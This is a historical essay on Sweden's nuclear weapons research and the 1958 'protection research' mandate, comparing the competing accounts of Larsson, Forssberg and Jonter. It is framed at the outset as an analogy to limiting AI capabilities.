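# Sweden's nuclear "protection research" and whether defensive AI research could preserve a similar option

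## Sweden's nuclear weapons research and the 1958 protection mandate

Sweden studied nuclear weapons from 1945 until the early 1970s but never built one. Its defence scientists worked without restrictions on their research until July 1958, when parliament ruled out design research, meaning research aimed directly at making a Swedish weapon. Parliament still funded research into the effects of nuclear weapons and defence against them, called *skyddsforskning*, or protection research. It did not rule out building a weapon, because the government wanted to leave that decision for later. People who want limits on certain AI capabilities face a similar problem, since defending against a capability usually requires some knowledge of how it works.

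*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) is the most detailed account drawn from the defence laboratory's own files. The historian Thomas Jonter wrote it for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, which wanted to show the International Atomic Energy Agency that all Swedish weapons work had stopped. That is a reason to read its account of the final years with some care. Its findings on the years around 1958 are more credible because they were awkward for the state that paid for them.

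### Why a non-aligned country considered the bomb

Sweden belonged to neither Cold War alliance. Norway and Denmark joined NATO in 1949 and could look to the United States for protection. Sweden had no such promise of protection, and its officers had to plan for a Soviet attack on their own. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) reports that Nils Swedlund, Supreme Commander of the armed forces in the 1950s, thought nuclear weapons would be useful primarily against an invasion but could also deter one. The planners therefore wanted tactical weapons for use against invading forces, light enough for an attack aircraft to carry. They eventually aimed for about 100.

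Non-alignment also meant that Sweden would have to make any nuclear weapons itself, preferably from Swedish uranium. In 1962, a group working for the Supreme Commander considered importing them but dismissed the idea, because relying on a foreign supplier would have undermined the policy the weapons were supposed to defend.

The Swedish National Defence Research Institute, or FOA (Försvarets forskningsanstalt), was responsible for finding out how. The government had set it up on 1 April 1945 to bring scattered military research together. FOA stood outside the military chain of command, but the Supreme Commander could commission studies from it and had a representative on its council. On 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, that representative asked FOA to report what was known about the atomic bomb. By the following summer, 27 researchers in FOA's physics department and another 27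 outside the institute were working on nuclear weapons. Much of the early work dealt with the effects of the bomb, though Jonter finds that there was interest in making one from the outset. Torsten Magnusson, the head of the physics department, was separating protection research from design research by December 1945, long before parliament had any reason to make that distinction.

AB Atomenergi (AE), a company the government founded in 1947 to develop nuclear energy, ran the civilian side. The state owned four-sevenths of it and private mining, steel and manufacturing firms owned the rest, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (Part 1)* (2009). The idea for pairing civilian and military work came from Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, at the end of 1945. The Americans had built reactors to make plutonium for bombs, and civilian nuclear power was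 a by-product. Ljunggren proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and get its weapon material as the by-product.

FOA and AE signed a formal agreement on 28 December 1949 that gave FOA the defence-related research and AE the industrial uses. Each would do paid work for the other and share its results as far as military secrecy allowed. In a serious military situation, AE would make its resources available to FOA. Jonter attributes the two bodies' close ties to the small number of trained people in the country and sees no hidden plan to put the civilian programme under military direction, though other writers have judged the arrangement more harshly.

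### From uranium to plutonium

A nuclear weapon needs a material whose atoms split readily when neutrons strike them, which in practice means uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and concentrating it requires a large and expensive enrichment plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but reactors produce it. FOA's scientists preferred plutonium from their first full study onwards, mainly because enrichment looked too complex and costly for a small country.

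In a reactor that runs on natural uranium, uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more uranium-235 and keep the reaction going. Atoms of uranium-238, the common kind, absorb others and turn into plutonium over a few days. The neutrons start out too fast to sustain the reaction, so the reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows them down. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, but heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer.

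This made heavy water attractive to Sweden. With enough of it, AE could run reactors on uranium from Sweden's plentiful but low-grade shale, without an enrichment plant or a foreign fuel supplier. Heavy water was harder to obtain than uranium. Norway sold it but might not sell enough, and a Swedish plant would cost more. Some suppliers also reserved the right to check how buyers used it, so the planners looked for heavy water they could buy or make free of inspection.

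To get weapon material from a reactor, a country also needs a reprocessing plant, a purpose-built chemical plant that separates the plutonium in the used fuel from leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Such a plant is a large industrial project because it has to dissolve and sort the fuel behind heavy shielding. In 1954, Jan Rydberg, the head of nuclear chemistry at FOA, and his colleague Sten Mogensen worked out plans and costs for one in a rock cavern, but Sweden never built it.

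Ljunggren's idea of using one reactor for both electricity and weapons plutonium also faced a fundamental difficulty. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is plutonium-240, which weapon designers do not want. To get weapons-grade plutonium, which contains little plutonium-240, operators must change the fuel more often than suits a power station. One reactor could still serve both purposes, but it would produce less electricity.

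### Four studies and a public quarrel

FOA studied the possibility of a Swedish bomb every few years, and its answer became more definite each time. The Chief of the Defence Staff asked for a first study in February 1948. Three months later, FOA recommended using plutonium from a graphite-moderated reactor and thought that a weapon would take eight years or more. FOA had little information to work from, since the Americans kept almost everything secret.

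Rydberg pressed for a new study in 1953. He argued that lighter weapons were now possible and that even a few would make an attack on Sweden far more difficult. Sigvard Eklund, who had left FOA to become head of research at the civilian company AE, wrote the secret military plan. He replaced graphite with heavy water, mainly because the reactor would then need less uranium. A small group from AE and the Atomic Committee, the government's advisers on nuclear energy, reviewed his work. They thought Sweden should try to make its own heavy water and that the uranium works should supply both civilian and military needs.

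Magnusson finished the third study in November 1955, shortly after the United States released much formerly secret information at a conference in Geneva. He concluded that Sweden could make a nuclear weapon if it had the plutonium. He also made the project easier to accept by arguing that most of the spending, and the plants themselves, would be useful to the civilian programme in any case, and that plutonium made for weapons could go back into reactors if Sweden decided against the bomb. By this reasoning, Sweden could prepare for years without committing itself to building a weapon.

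The Supreme Commander ordered a fourth study in May 1957 and wanted it by August, because he expected politicians would soon have to decide. AE delivered its part, on the choice of reactor, in January 1958. Its engineers now favoured a reactor that would make only weapons plutonium, because frequent fuel changes and other technical problems made a dual-purpose reactor unattractive. This already cast some doubt on the plan to get the bomb as a by-product of civilian power, half a year before parliament voted.

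Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists knew about this work. The commander of the air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, had said publicly in 1952 that Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons, but serious debate began in 1954, when Swedlund called for them in an official defence report, ÖB-54. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959, and the political parties had to take a position. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals leaned that way, and the Centre Party had no position yet.

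The governing Social Democrats were split. Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first wanted the weapons. He had studied physics at university, read scientific papers on the subject and took advice from an old friend, the physicist Torsten Gustafson. His opponents were a pacifist wing of the party and, above all, the Federation of Social Democratic Women, led by Inga Thorsson. The foreign minister, Östen Undén, focused on international disarmament.

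In February 1956 Erlander told the party board that there was no need to decide yet, because the government did not know enough about the technical side and a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first reason is slightly at odds with Magnusson's study from three months earlier, although the cost and the supply of materials were still quite uncertain. Thorsson and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out in protest. The rest of the board agreed to put off the decision until 1958.

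Jonter points out that both camps had something to gain from the delay, since opponents could keep campaigning and working for disarmament while supporters continued the technical preparations.

### The decision of July 1958

A 1957 poll found 40 per cent of Swedes in favour of nuclear weapons, 36 per cent against and 24 per cent unsure. On 4 July 1958, FOA finished drawing up two research programmes, one for each decision parliament might make. The L-programme, named after *laddning* (explosive charge), would produce the basis for a Swedish nuclear device. The S-programme, named after *skydd* (protection), was for use if parliament rejected nuclear weapons.

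Under the S-programme, FOA would study how an enemy might use nuclear weapons, so that the armed forces could plan operations, choose tactics and design tanks, fortifications and other equipment to withstand them. Sweden needed this defence work whether or not it ever had a bomb. But the S-programme was not much smaller than the L-programme, which was for designing a weapon. FOA estimated that the S-programme would need 283 people and 100 million kronor, and the L-programme 395 people and about 120 million kronor. The S-programme also included making plutonium, though not necessarily of weapons grade. If Sweden refused the L-programme, it would therefore still have over two-thirds as many staff as FOA wanted for designing a weapon, and they would be working in related fields.

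The government recommended the S-programme. In the defence bill, it argued that Sweden was not ready to decide about nuclear weapons, and it excluded research aimed directly at designing them unless parliament decided otherwise. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision would be premature. The Conservatives said they favoured tactical nuclear weapons but did not ask for a final vote. Parliament passed the bill that month, approving the S-programme and rejecting the L-programme.

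The Swedish name for the policy behind this was "freedom of action." It meant postponing the decision while keeping both answers possible. If the world became more dangerous and Sweden chose the bomb, its years of protection research would have limited the delay. If disarmament made progress, Sweden could reject the bomb without having to give anything up. In December 1959, a Social Democratic committee chaired by Erlander, with Olof Palme as its secretary, judged that the decision about the weapon could wait until at least the mid-1960s and that parliament need not take up design research before 1963.

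FOA was in a harder position because it had to supply the government and the Supreme Commander with the facts for a later decision about the bomb, but was under orders not to do the research that would yield the most useful facts. Jonter calls this an inherent contradiction.

### Latent capability and hedging

Sweden had what political scientists call latent capability, the ability to start a nuclear weapons programme, whether or not the state has decided to do so. Jonter takes the idea from the American political scientist Stephen Meyer, who in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1986) divided the process of acquiring nuclear weapons into four steps: a state decides to acquire latent capability, reaches it, decides to manufacture nuclear weapons, and possesses them.

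By Meyer's fairly demanding standard, a state has a weapons programme when it has begun work that should yield an average of at least one device a year for several years. He also graded latent capability by how long a first weapon would take: up to six years for a country starting with no nuclear industry, two or three for one with a modest industry, and at most two for one that has nearly everything except the weapons factory.

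Sweden reached the second step but never took the third. It is harder to say when it took the first, because there was no single clear decision, only a series of commissions from the military and annual grants from parliament. Meyer dated Sweden's latent capability to 1957, relying on a dissertation based on open sources. Jonter, who used FOA's files, prefers 1955, though he concedes that Magnusson's study of that year may have been too optimistic. Under either date, Sweden already had latent capability when parliament confined FOA to protection research, so the mandate could only preserve that capability or let it decay.

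Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, writes that by 1968 Sweden had a nuclear programme capable of producing weapons within a few years. In 2001 he had denied that Sweden ever had a nuclear weapons programme. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one uses Meyer's definition, which requires a political decision to start production, and no Swedish government ever made that decision.

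Hedging, the other term, is a state's policy of deliberately keeping a weapons option open without deciding to build the weapon. A country may have latent capability without giving any thought to weapons, simply because it has a nuclear power industry and good engineers. Meyer counted 35 countries with latent capability in 1982, and it would be odd to call all of them hedgers. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite asks why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. He gives most of the credit to the United States and the political climate it created, but also offers hedging as an alternative explanation for the behavior of many states. In a later chapter, Levite (2019) asks in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* why so many states that started towards the bomb never acquired it.

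Freedom of action fits the description of hedging well, but some who voted for it may not have meant to hedge. Swedlund wanted the weapons and accepted a delay, while Thorsson wanted none and could use the delay to campaign. Erlander had begun to have doubts in 1957 and had a party to hold together. Sweden seems to have ended up with a hedge because its leaders could not agree.

### Chronology

The protection mandate came ten years before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The 1958 limit on FOA's research was a domestic compromise that no treaty required. It preserved the option of building nuclear weapons, but the Swedish government had in practice already given up that option by the time Sweden signed the NPT.

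- **1945:** The government sets up FOA in April. In August the Supreme Commander's representative asks it for a report on the atomic bomb.
- **1958:** In July parliament approves the S-programme and rejects the L-programme.
- **1960:** The government turns down FOA's request for money to prepare the basis for a weapon design. In May it issues a directive that sets limits to protection research.
- **1962:** In February a group working for the Supreme Commander recommends acquiring nuclear weapons capability step by step. From the new fiscal year the government no longer issues directives with an explicit ban on research for manufacture.
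- **1966:** The government refuses the preparations that the military wants in order to shorten the time to a weapon, and parliament agrees. In practice this ends the plans for a Swedish bomb.
- **1968:** Parliament passes a defence bill in which the government states that nuclear weapons are not in Sweden's interest. Sweden signs the NPT on 19 August.
- **1970:** Sweden ratifies the NPT on 9 January. FOA turns its nuclear chemistry department over to materials research.
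- **1972:** FOA ends its plutonium experiments and shuts down the plutonium work at its Ursvik laboratory.
- **1974:** The Ågesta reactor, which planners had once considered as a source of weapons plutonium, stops operating. Sweden establishes the Nuclear Power Inspectorate.

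## Three accounts of what the protection research was for

FOA ended its plutonium experiments in 1972, and for more than a decade hardly anyone outside the government looked closely at what it had done under the 1958 mandate. Scholars studied official policy and the public debate, mainly through open sources. The political scientist Stefan Lindström later accused Swedish researchers of "archive-blindness," saying they were too attached to the country's image of itself as a neutral state to look in the archives. Sweden had also become a prominent disarmament negotiator, which made it awkward to bring up the Social Democrats' earlier support for a Swedish bomb. Jonter thinks Lindström may well be right, since FOA had never completely closed its archive to researchers.

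A journalist, a government lawyer and a historian have written the three main accounts of the research. All three say that work done in the name of protection also helped keep a Swedish bomb possible. They disagree about whether parliament had allowed this, how far the work went and who knew about it.

### A secret bomb programme

The journalist was Christer Larsson of the technical magazine *Ny Teknik*, which published the first of his articles on 25 April 1985, after a year's work. *History of the Swedish Atom Bomb* (Larsson, 1985) described a weapons project that a handful of technicians, officers and politicians close to Erlander had kept from the Swedish people and parliament. Larsson had interviewed hundreds of people who took part in the research directly or indirectly. He had also obtained many secret documents from FOA and the Defence Staff by challenging their classification. The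 magazine thanked both institutions for their courtesy and regretted that Olof Palme, who had been secretary of the Social Democrats' 1959 committee and was by then prime minister, had not been equally open.

Jonter summarises the charges Larsson made over the whole series, which ran into 1986. The inner circle misled parliament and even part of the government. It used secret funds to pay for producing plutonium, researching weapon designs and making weapon components, all of which broke parliament's guidelines for FOA. FOA and the civilian company AE had coordinated their programmes since about 1950 so that military aims would steer the civilian work. By 1965 the preparations were complete, and Larsson believed Sweden could have had its first weapon six months after parliament agreed.

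The documents that have come out since then support part of this. Until 1985 the government denied that Sweden had been developing nuclear weapons in the 1960s. But FOA had kept studying how to make weapons-grade plutonium, and what it would cost, after parliament rejected the L-programme for designing a weapon. Jonter thinks Larsson exaggerated, but agrees with him that it was odd for Sigvard Eklund to write the military's secret plan in 1953 while he was head of research at AE, since AE and FOA had agreed that defence research was FOA's job. A reader who compared these studies with the 1958 decision could reasonably wonder what the decision had prevented.

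Larsson's sources were weaker evidence that all this amounted to a bomb programme. Military planners cost and schedule many things that nobody builds. A plan to produce a given number of bombs a year shows that someone wanted the figures, but a government that had deliberately postponed its decision would want them too. The interviews have a different weakness. Andreas Persbo, an arms control specialist who wrote about the case on Arms Control Wonk, notes that the work was divided into compartments and that nobody had access to all of it. Larsson was asking people to recall their own part, in many cases after twenty years or more. For the same reasons, a participant's sincere memory that there was no bomb programme is also limited evidence.

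His claim that the military steered the civilian programme has held up worst. When advisers from AE and the government's Atomic Committee reviewed Eklund's plan in 1953, they worried that it would draw scarce researchers away from universities and industry, and they wanted to postpone the military programme for a few years. By 1965 senior officers were complaining that the civilian programme ignored the needs of a weapon, which they would have had no reason to do if they had been in charge of it. The question was still unsettled enough for the Nuclear Power Inspectorate to commission a follow-up. *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden* (Jonter, 2002) dealt specifically with the co-operation between civilian and military research.

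The government responded to Larsson within days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*, the defence minister, Anders Thunborg, called reports that Sweden possessed nuclear weapons "utterly false." He could easily deny this, because Larsson had written about a bomb that Sweden never finished. Larsson charged that the government and the military had defied parliament with secret research and had made plans for ten bombs a year, each as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Thunborg assigned Olof Forssberg, a lawyer in his own ministry, to investigate those charges.

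Folkkampanjen, a Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, did not wait for the result before writing that *Ny Teknik* had "finally revealed" the country's nuclear strategy. The campaign added that supporters of the bomb had disregarded parliament's 1968 decision against nuclear weapons even after Sweden joined the NPT.

### Research within the rules

Forssberg headed the defence ministry's legal secretariat and had full access to FOA's archive. He published his findings in 1987 as *Svensk kärnvapenforskning 1945–1972* (Swedish nuclear weapons research), rejecting Larsson's account on almost every point. In the conclusions that Jonter quotes, Forssberg found that FOA had followed the government's regulations, and that the government knew what the research contained, kept parliament informed and respected the conditions parliament attached to the money.

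Forssberg's case depends on a close reading of parliament's decision. He argued that the 1958 bill excluded research aimed directly at design but did not ban every activity whose results might be useful to a weapon designer. On his reading, FOA could seek any knowledge it needed to work out what a nuclear weapon would do to a Swedish town or tank, even though the same knowledge would help someone build a bomb. He believed that parliament understood this and accepted that the research would have some design content after 1958.

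Forssberg read the government's later instructions the same way. The directives for the fiscal years 1960/61 and 1961/62 barred FOA from research directed towards basic technical and economic information for making and testing nuclear weapons. He thought this went further than parliament had and was hard to reconcile with freedom of action, and he suggested that this may be why the government dropped the ban in 1962. He added that FOA's approved research programmes changed little over the next few years, which reassured him that FOA had not used the opportunity to turn to weapon design. A more sceptical reader could take it as a sign that the ban had never held FOA back.

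He also answered Larsson's more specific charges. He argued that the 1949 agreement between FOA and AE was natural and necessary for a country with so few people trained in the field. The 1953 commission, he said, had gone to Eklund personally and not to AE, so Eklund's plan expressed his own views and not the company's. He also said that FOA had never used more than half a kilogram of plutonium, and that it was not weapons-grade by FOA's standards at the time. Jonter later went through the registers of nuclear materials and confirmed that FOA never had more than half a kilogram in use at once, though it used about 0.7 kilograms in all. Half a kilogram was enough for learning to handle the metal, but a single bomb needed about 6 kilograms, according to FOA's 1955 study.

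Forssberg concluded that the main purpose of the research was to learn what the armed forces needed to know for tactics and protection. But he also called preserving Sweden's freedom to make its own nuclear weapons "an important secondary motive up to 1968." He was defending the government's conduct, which would have been easier if the research had been only about protection, so his admission is some of the best evidence that the mandate helped to preserve the option of building a bomb.

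For eight years, nobody outside the government could check Forssberg's inquiry, because the information behind it remained secret until 4 May 1995. Forssberg was also a defence ministry lawyer judging his own ministry and its laboratory, and he asked whether FOA had obeyed its instructions. After 1962 FOA was under no explicit government ban, so its obedience in those years reveals little about what it was working towards.

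### The scientists' view

People who had worked at FOA generally defended its record. Anders Fröman, a former associate professor there, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons research in the institute's fiftieth-anniversary history, published in 1995, and a record of a 1993 seminar on the subject. He helped Jonter get documents declassified from 1998 onwards and read a draft of his study. Jonter thanks him for clearing up many technical misunderstandings and reports that Fröman did not accept all his conclusions, especially those about protection research. Jonter does not give Fröman's reasons.

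FOA's older papers make it fairly easy to see why a scientist there might object. In early 1949, the heads of the chemistry and physics departments wrote down what they wanted from the coming agreement with AE. They thought the joint work should cover both the design and the effects of nuclear weapons, whether or not the politicians decided to produce any, because it would help with protection and might also be useful for civilian nuclear energy. They also wanted to track radioactive substances used as weapons, train a group of researchers for the defence forces, and be ready to use atomic bombs if another power supplied them. People who thought this way had always seen knowing how a bomb works as part of knowing how to survive one, so Parliament's 1958 distinction divided what they considered a single subject.

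In January 1963, Jan Rydberg, the nuclear chemist who had planned the plutonium separation plant, discussed the protection research with Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Rydberg said that Sweden had no weapons programme, but that the research produced knowledge that would be of practical value if the country ever decided to have one.

This is a good argument for allowing FOA some knowledge of weapon design, and Jonter accepts it up to a point. It is a weaker argument for the studies of Swedish production. To protect soldiers and civilians from a Soviet bomb, FOA needed some idea of the bomb's yield, radiation and perhaps construction, but it didn't need to know how much a Swedish plutonium factory would cost.

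### A label with political uses

Jonter agrees with Forssberg that protection was the most important part of FOA's research, that parliament never banned every conceivable preparation for a bomb, and that Larsson went too far in saying that a small circle had deceived parliament. But he does not accept that FOA always kept within its limits.

Jonter separates technical questions from economic ones. In September 1959 FOA asked AE to examine the technical and economic requirements for producing weapons-grade plutonium. Jonter is willing to count the technical work as protection research, because it only prepared information for a later decision and nobody was using such plutonium yet. He doubts that the cost calculations qualify, because they seem aimed directly at production. He is firmer about the period after May 1960, when a directive expressly ruled out research directed towards basic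 technical and economic information for manufacture. FOA had ordered AE's reports on a plutonium factory before the directive, but they kept arriving that summer with detailed costs. Jonter concludes that FOA overstepped its limits "at least in a couple of instances" between 1958 and 1962.

Jonter considers two ways to clear FOA of breaking the ban. First, the directive may have bound FOA but not the Supreme Commander, who wanted the information for his own studies, so FOA was only passing his questions on to AE. Second, FOA's scientists may have changed roles. They respected the ban while doing protection research, and when the Supreme Commander asked about Swedish production, they put that research aside and advised him using what they had already learned. Jonter thinks either defence might work in principle. But if the Supreme Commander could get the forbidden information simply by asking,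 the ban did not restrict much, and Jonter asks whether protection research was just for show.

His main thesis is that the government adopted the term "protection research" to escape criticism. It had a divided party to hold together and could not openly approve work on a bomb. It also needed that work, because Sweden had no real freedom of action unless it knew what a bomb would involve. Calling the research protection let the government satisfy both demands. On this reading, it dropped the written ban in 1962 because the ban had become an obstacle and asking parliament for wider powers would have been too risky while opposition to nuclear weapons was growing.

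Forssberg argues that the ban ended because it was stricter than parliament had intended, and the texts give him some support. The 1958 bill mentions only research aimed directly at design, while the 1960 directive also covers economic information. Jonter objects that if parliament had already been so permissive, the Social Democratic committee would not have urged the government in 1959 to broaden protection research, and the defence minister, Sven Andersson, would not have called for the same in 1960. Andersson's reasons for refusing FOA money that year also support Jonter. FOA wanted to start collecting basic technical and economic information for a future decision on building weapons. Andersson said that, in line with the government's 1958 position, he still could not support this, so he evidently thought the government had ruled out such work from the start.

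Jonter's evidence is better on what FOA did than on why the government acted as it did, because he was reading a laboratory's files and any political game would have been played among ministers. He admits that nobody knows why the ban disappeared and that finding out would take a study of the government, parliament and the military. He assumes that Andersson knew about the plutonium studies, because the minister was so deeply involved in defence planning. That is a reasonable guess, but he cites no document for it.

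Jonter's study is also less independent of the other accounts than it looks. More than twenty of its footnotes cite background material that Forssberg assembled for his inquiry, and Fröman helped with the declassification. Neither man was trying to discredit FOA, which makes the oversteps Jonter found more believable. It is harder to know what he missed, because some documents were still secret in 2001 because of the NPT or national security, though Jonter believed he had seen everything relevant to his task.

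Jonter is also inconsistent about whether this work amounted to a weapons programme. Under the definition he took from Meyer, Sweden would not have had one, since no government decided to start production. Yet in the same 2001 study he described "the military nuclear weapons programme" as part of civilian nuclear energy development, and in 2019 he wrote that Sweden had worked for more than 20 years on "a program capable of producing its own arsenal." Someone could accept every fact in his study and still call the work a weapons programme, as several writers do.

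### A weapons programme in all but name

The American analyst Paul Cole studied the case for the RAND Corporation in *Sweden Without the Bomb* (1994), part of a project on how states decide to acquire or give up nuclear weapons. One library catalogue lists the CIA's Office of Research and Development among the book's corporate authors. That may help explain why the book focuses on Sweden's reasons for stopping and looks for lessons about other countries that could build a bomb. Whether FOA had followed a Swedish ministry's directives mattered less for that purpose.

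Two years later the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, published Cole's *Atomic Bombast* (1996). The Center's introduction to the study describes "a de facto nuclear weapons program" that Sweden sustained while its leaders advocated disarmament. They kept postponing a decision on production while research on weapon design continued. This is close to Larsson's view, without his emphasis on a conspiracy. The introduction goes too far when it says that everything was in place for Sweden to become a nuclear weapon state by the late 1950s. In its weapon plan of July 1958, FOA expected the first 10 kilograms of plutonium in 1965 and a prototype a year later.

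Cole also argues that the government's cover story, years of official talk about disarmament and neutrality, helped turn the public against nuclear weapons, so when the time came to build them, Sweden's leaders feared a political backlash. If he is right, the government used a public message that weakened the option it was trying to keep open. RAND's summary of his 1994 book also suggests that the most effective way to keep a country from going nuclear may be to make it better at nuclear strategy. Sweden had trained defence specialists who could work out what a small arsenal would actually do for the country. According to the Stimson Center's introduction, Sweden's leaders concluded, among other things, that Swedish bombs would make the country a more likely target in a war between the superpowers. The research that kept the weapon possible may therefore also have made it less attractive.

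It is harder to tell which account the Swedish scholar Wilhelm Agrell supports. He published a book on non-alignment and atomic bombs in 1985, the year of Larsson's articles, and Jonter refers readers to it for the military's side of the story. For his Arms Control Wonk article, Persbo drew on Agrell's 2002 book on the subject, Larsson's work and a 2008 Swedish radio documentary. Persbo concluded that the defensive programme "remained a systematic offensive programme" and that the case shows how easily a state can hide its intentions behind defensive military research. He does not specify what he took from each source, so these conclusions should not be attributed to Agrell. At most, they suggest that Agrell's findings are compatible with a view close to Larsson's.

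Persbo also reports that around 1959 Erlander made it clear to the Supreme Commander that protection research included work on the weapon itself. The phrase for this was *utvidgad skyddsforskning*, or expanded protection research. If confirmed, this would help Jonter's case a good deal, because it is the kind of evidence about the government's intentions that Jonter did not find in FOA's files. But Persbo names no document or witness for it.

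### Where the accounts part

Writers disagree about whether FOA broke the rules largely because they apply different rules. Larsson judged FOA against a ban on all preparations for a bomb, which parliament does not seem to have imposed. Forssberg judged it against the wording of the 1958 bill, and Jonter against both the bill and the stricter wording of the 1960 directive. The same piece of work could have met Forssberg's standard and failed Jonter's, so the dates and contents of the individual studies matter.

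They also differ on how near Sweden came to a bomb. Larsson puts it six months away, which would mean that FOA had practically finished the job under cover of protection research. Jonter puts it years away. He describes a country that had learned how to build a weapon but still lacked most of the plants it would need, so on his account the mandate preserved mainly knowledge.

The years after 1968 need a separate explanation, because by then Sweden had signed the NPT and no longer claimed to be keeping its options open. Forssberg dates the end of the secondary motive to 1968, and Jonter describes what followed as a phasing-out. Larsson's account continues to 1972, when FOA set off ten explosions involving plutonium. The institute told reporters that these were approved research into protection.

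The last disagreement is about who knew of the research. Larsson wrote that parliament and some ministers did not know about it. Forssberg replied that the parliamentary committee on defence was entitled to see the secret information. Jonter agrees, but thinks most members of parliament never used the opportunity and had little idea of what was going on. Deliberate deception is therefore the least well supported of Larsson's charges, though the right to see the information was a weak check because hardly anyone used it.

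More evidence about the ministers may still emerge. Persbo wrote in 2009 that the most sensitive papers were under a 70-year secrecy rule, which would keep those from the early 1960s closed until the early 2030s. He also mentioned a suspicion that the most important papers never reached an archive. Under Swedish law, notes that officials write only to aid their memory are private, and nobody has to keep or release them.

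## Where protection research ended and weapon design began

The government changed FOA's mandate more than once, so whether FOA kept to it depends on when the work was done. In 1958 the government told parliament that FOA would not work directly on weapon design. In May 1960 it forbade FOA to gather information for manufacturing a weapon, and it lifted that ban from July 1962. FOA's most disputed work, a series of studies on making weapons-grade plutonium in Sweden, spanned all of these changes.

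### The wording of the rule

In the 1958 defence bill, the government wrote that there was "no question of research aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" and that such work would need a decision by parliament. Jonter found nothing else in the bill that fixed an outer limit. Because of the words "aimed directly," the limit depended on purpose. Two physicists could make the same calculation of how much plutonium a bomb needs, one to estimate the yield of a Soviet weapon and the other to design a Swedish one, and only the second would break the rule. The limit also covered only design, not making plutonium, choosing a reactor or working out what a bomb would cost.

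FOA's S-programme for protection research seemed to add a limit on the grade of the plutonium, which an outsider could check without knowing anyone's purpose. But Jonter describes this limit in two ways. When he summarises the programme, he writes that the plutonium "need not be weapons grade," which only means that FOA could manage with poorer material. When he judges FOA's conduct, he treats the limit as a ban on weapons-grade plutonium. Only a ban would have kept FOA away from the material a bomb needs, but in his 2002 study he returns to the milder version.

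The Social Democratic committee that reported in December 1959 thought nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and weapon design. It wanted the government to broaden protection research, write guidelines for it and decide doubtful cases, which FOA would formally submit to the King. Jonter describes no case that FOA submitted this way, though the plutonium studies would have been an obvious candidate.

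The committee said that protection research could never yield enough for a Swedish weapon, because a designer would also need more exact calculations in some areas, as well as laboratory experiments and tests with weapons-grade material. This limit is more practical than the test in the bill, since it is easier to find out whether a laboratory has weapons-grade plutonium than why its staff want to know a critical mass. It would also have let FOA go a long way towards a bomb. The committee could accept this limit because it expected the experiments to depend on the growth of the civilian nuclear programme, so Sweden would lose nothing by postponing design research for a few years.

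In the 1960 budget bill, Defence Minister Andersson refused FOA the 5.6 million kronor it wanted for collecting design information, but promised a proposal to expand protection research. In its directive for the fiscal year 1960/61, issued on 5 May 1960, the government told FOA to follow a programme approved by the head of the defence ministry and to study the effects of different types of nuclear weapons, the conditions for using them in combat, and the methods and equipment needed for protection. As Jonter quotes it, the directive ruled out any research meant to yield "basic technical and economic information" for making or testing nuclear weapons.

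The permission was broad. The conditions for using nuclear weapons in combat are much the same whoever uses them, so FOA could learn much that would also help a Swedish commander. But the ban had moved from design to manufacture, which includes reactors, plutonium and costs. This may be why Jonter describes the directive in one place as the expansion Andersson had promised and in another as a restraint that hindered FOA.

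The government issued similar guidelines for 1961/62 but left out the ban from 1962/63 onward. FOA kept submitting its research proposals every year, although it no longer had to. Jonter counts only the four years from July 1958 to June 1962 as directly affected by parliament's decisions on protection research. That period seems too short, because the sentence he quotes from the 1958 bill has no end date and parliament never took the decision that would have lifted the restriction. Research aimed directly at design should therefore have remained prohibited after 1962.

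### Two research plans of similar size

FOA's two plans of July 1958 give some idea of how much the permitted and forbidden work overlapped. FOA wanted 283 people and 100 million kronor for protection research (S), and 395 people and about 120 million kronor for designing a weapon (L). Parliament approved the protection plan, which had 72 per cent of the staff and 83 per cent of the cost of the weapon plan it rejected.

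These percentages are uncertain. Jonter gives the cost of L for 1959 to 1965 but states no period for S. FOA finished the plans on the same day and filed them under consecutive numbers, so they probably cover the same years. If S covered fewer years, it may have cost as much per year as L, or more. The staff figures may not be comparable either. In August 1957 FOA had estimated that weapon work would need at most 387 people, in its last phase. L's 395 is close to that, so it is probably also a peak, but the 283 for S could be a peak or an average.

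Neither plan's budget could have covered the plants needed to make a bomb. Magnusson's 1955 study had estimated that making three plutonium weapons a year would require an investment of 250 million kronor, twice the total cost of L.

Even if the periods match, the percentages compare only the size of the plans. A biologist who studies radiation sickness and a metallurgist who casts plutonium each count as one person. Parliament could not have ended the work on shelters and fallout by choosing L, and how much the plans overlapped depends on whether L included this work. If it did, most of the people in S would have had the same jobs under L, and weapon design would have taken only 112 more people and 20 million more kronor. If FOA meant to run protection research alongside L, the two plans might not have shared any posts. Jonter presents S and L as alternatives, one for a yes and one for a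 no, which fits the first reading slightly better but is not conclusive.

Projects that FOA had started before the vote provide better evidence of overlap. In March 1958 FOA and the civilian company AE formed a joint group on plutonium and planned a laboratory at Ursvik, outside Stockholm. The laboratory was planned when parliament might still have chosen L, but it was finished under S, with sealed boxes for handling the toxic material and a vacuum furnace for casting plutonium metal.

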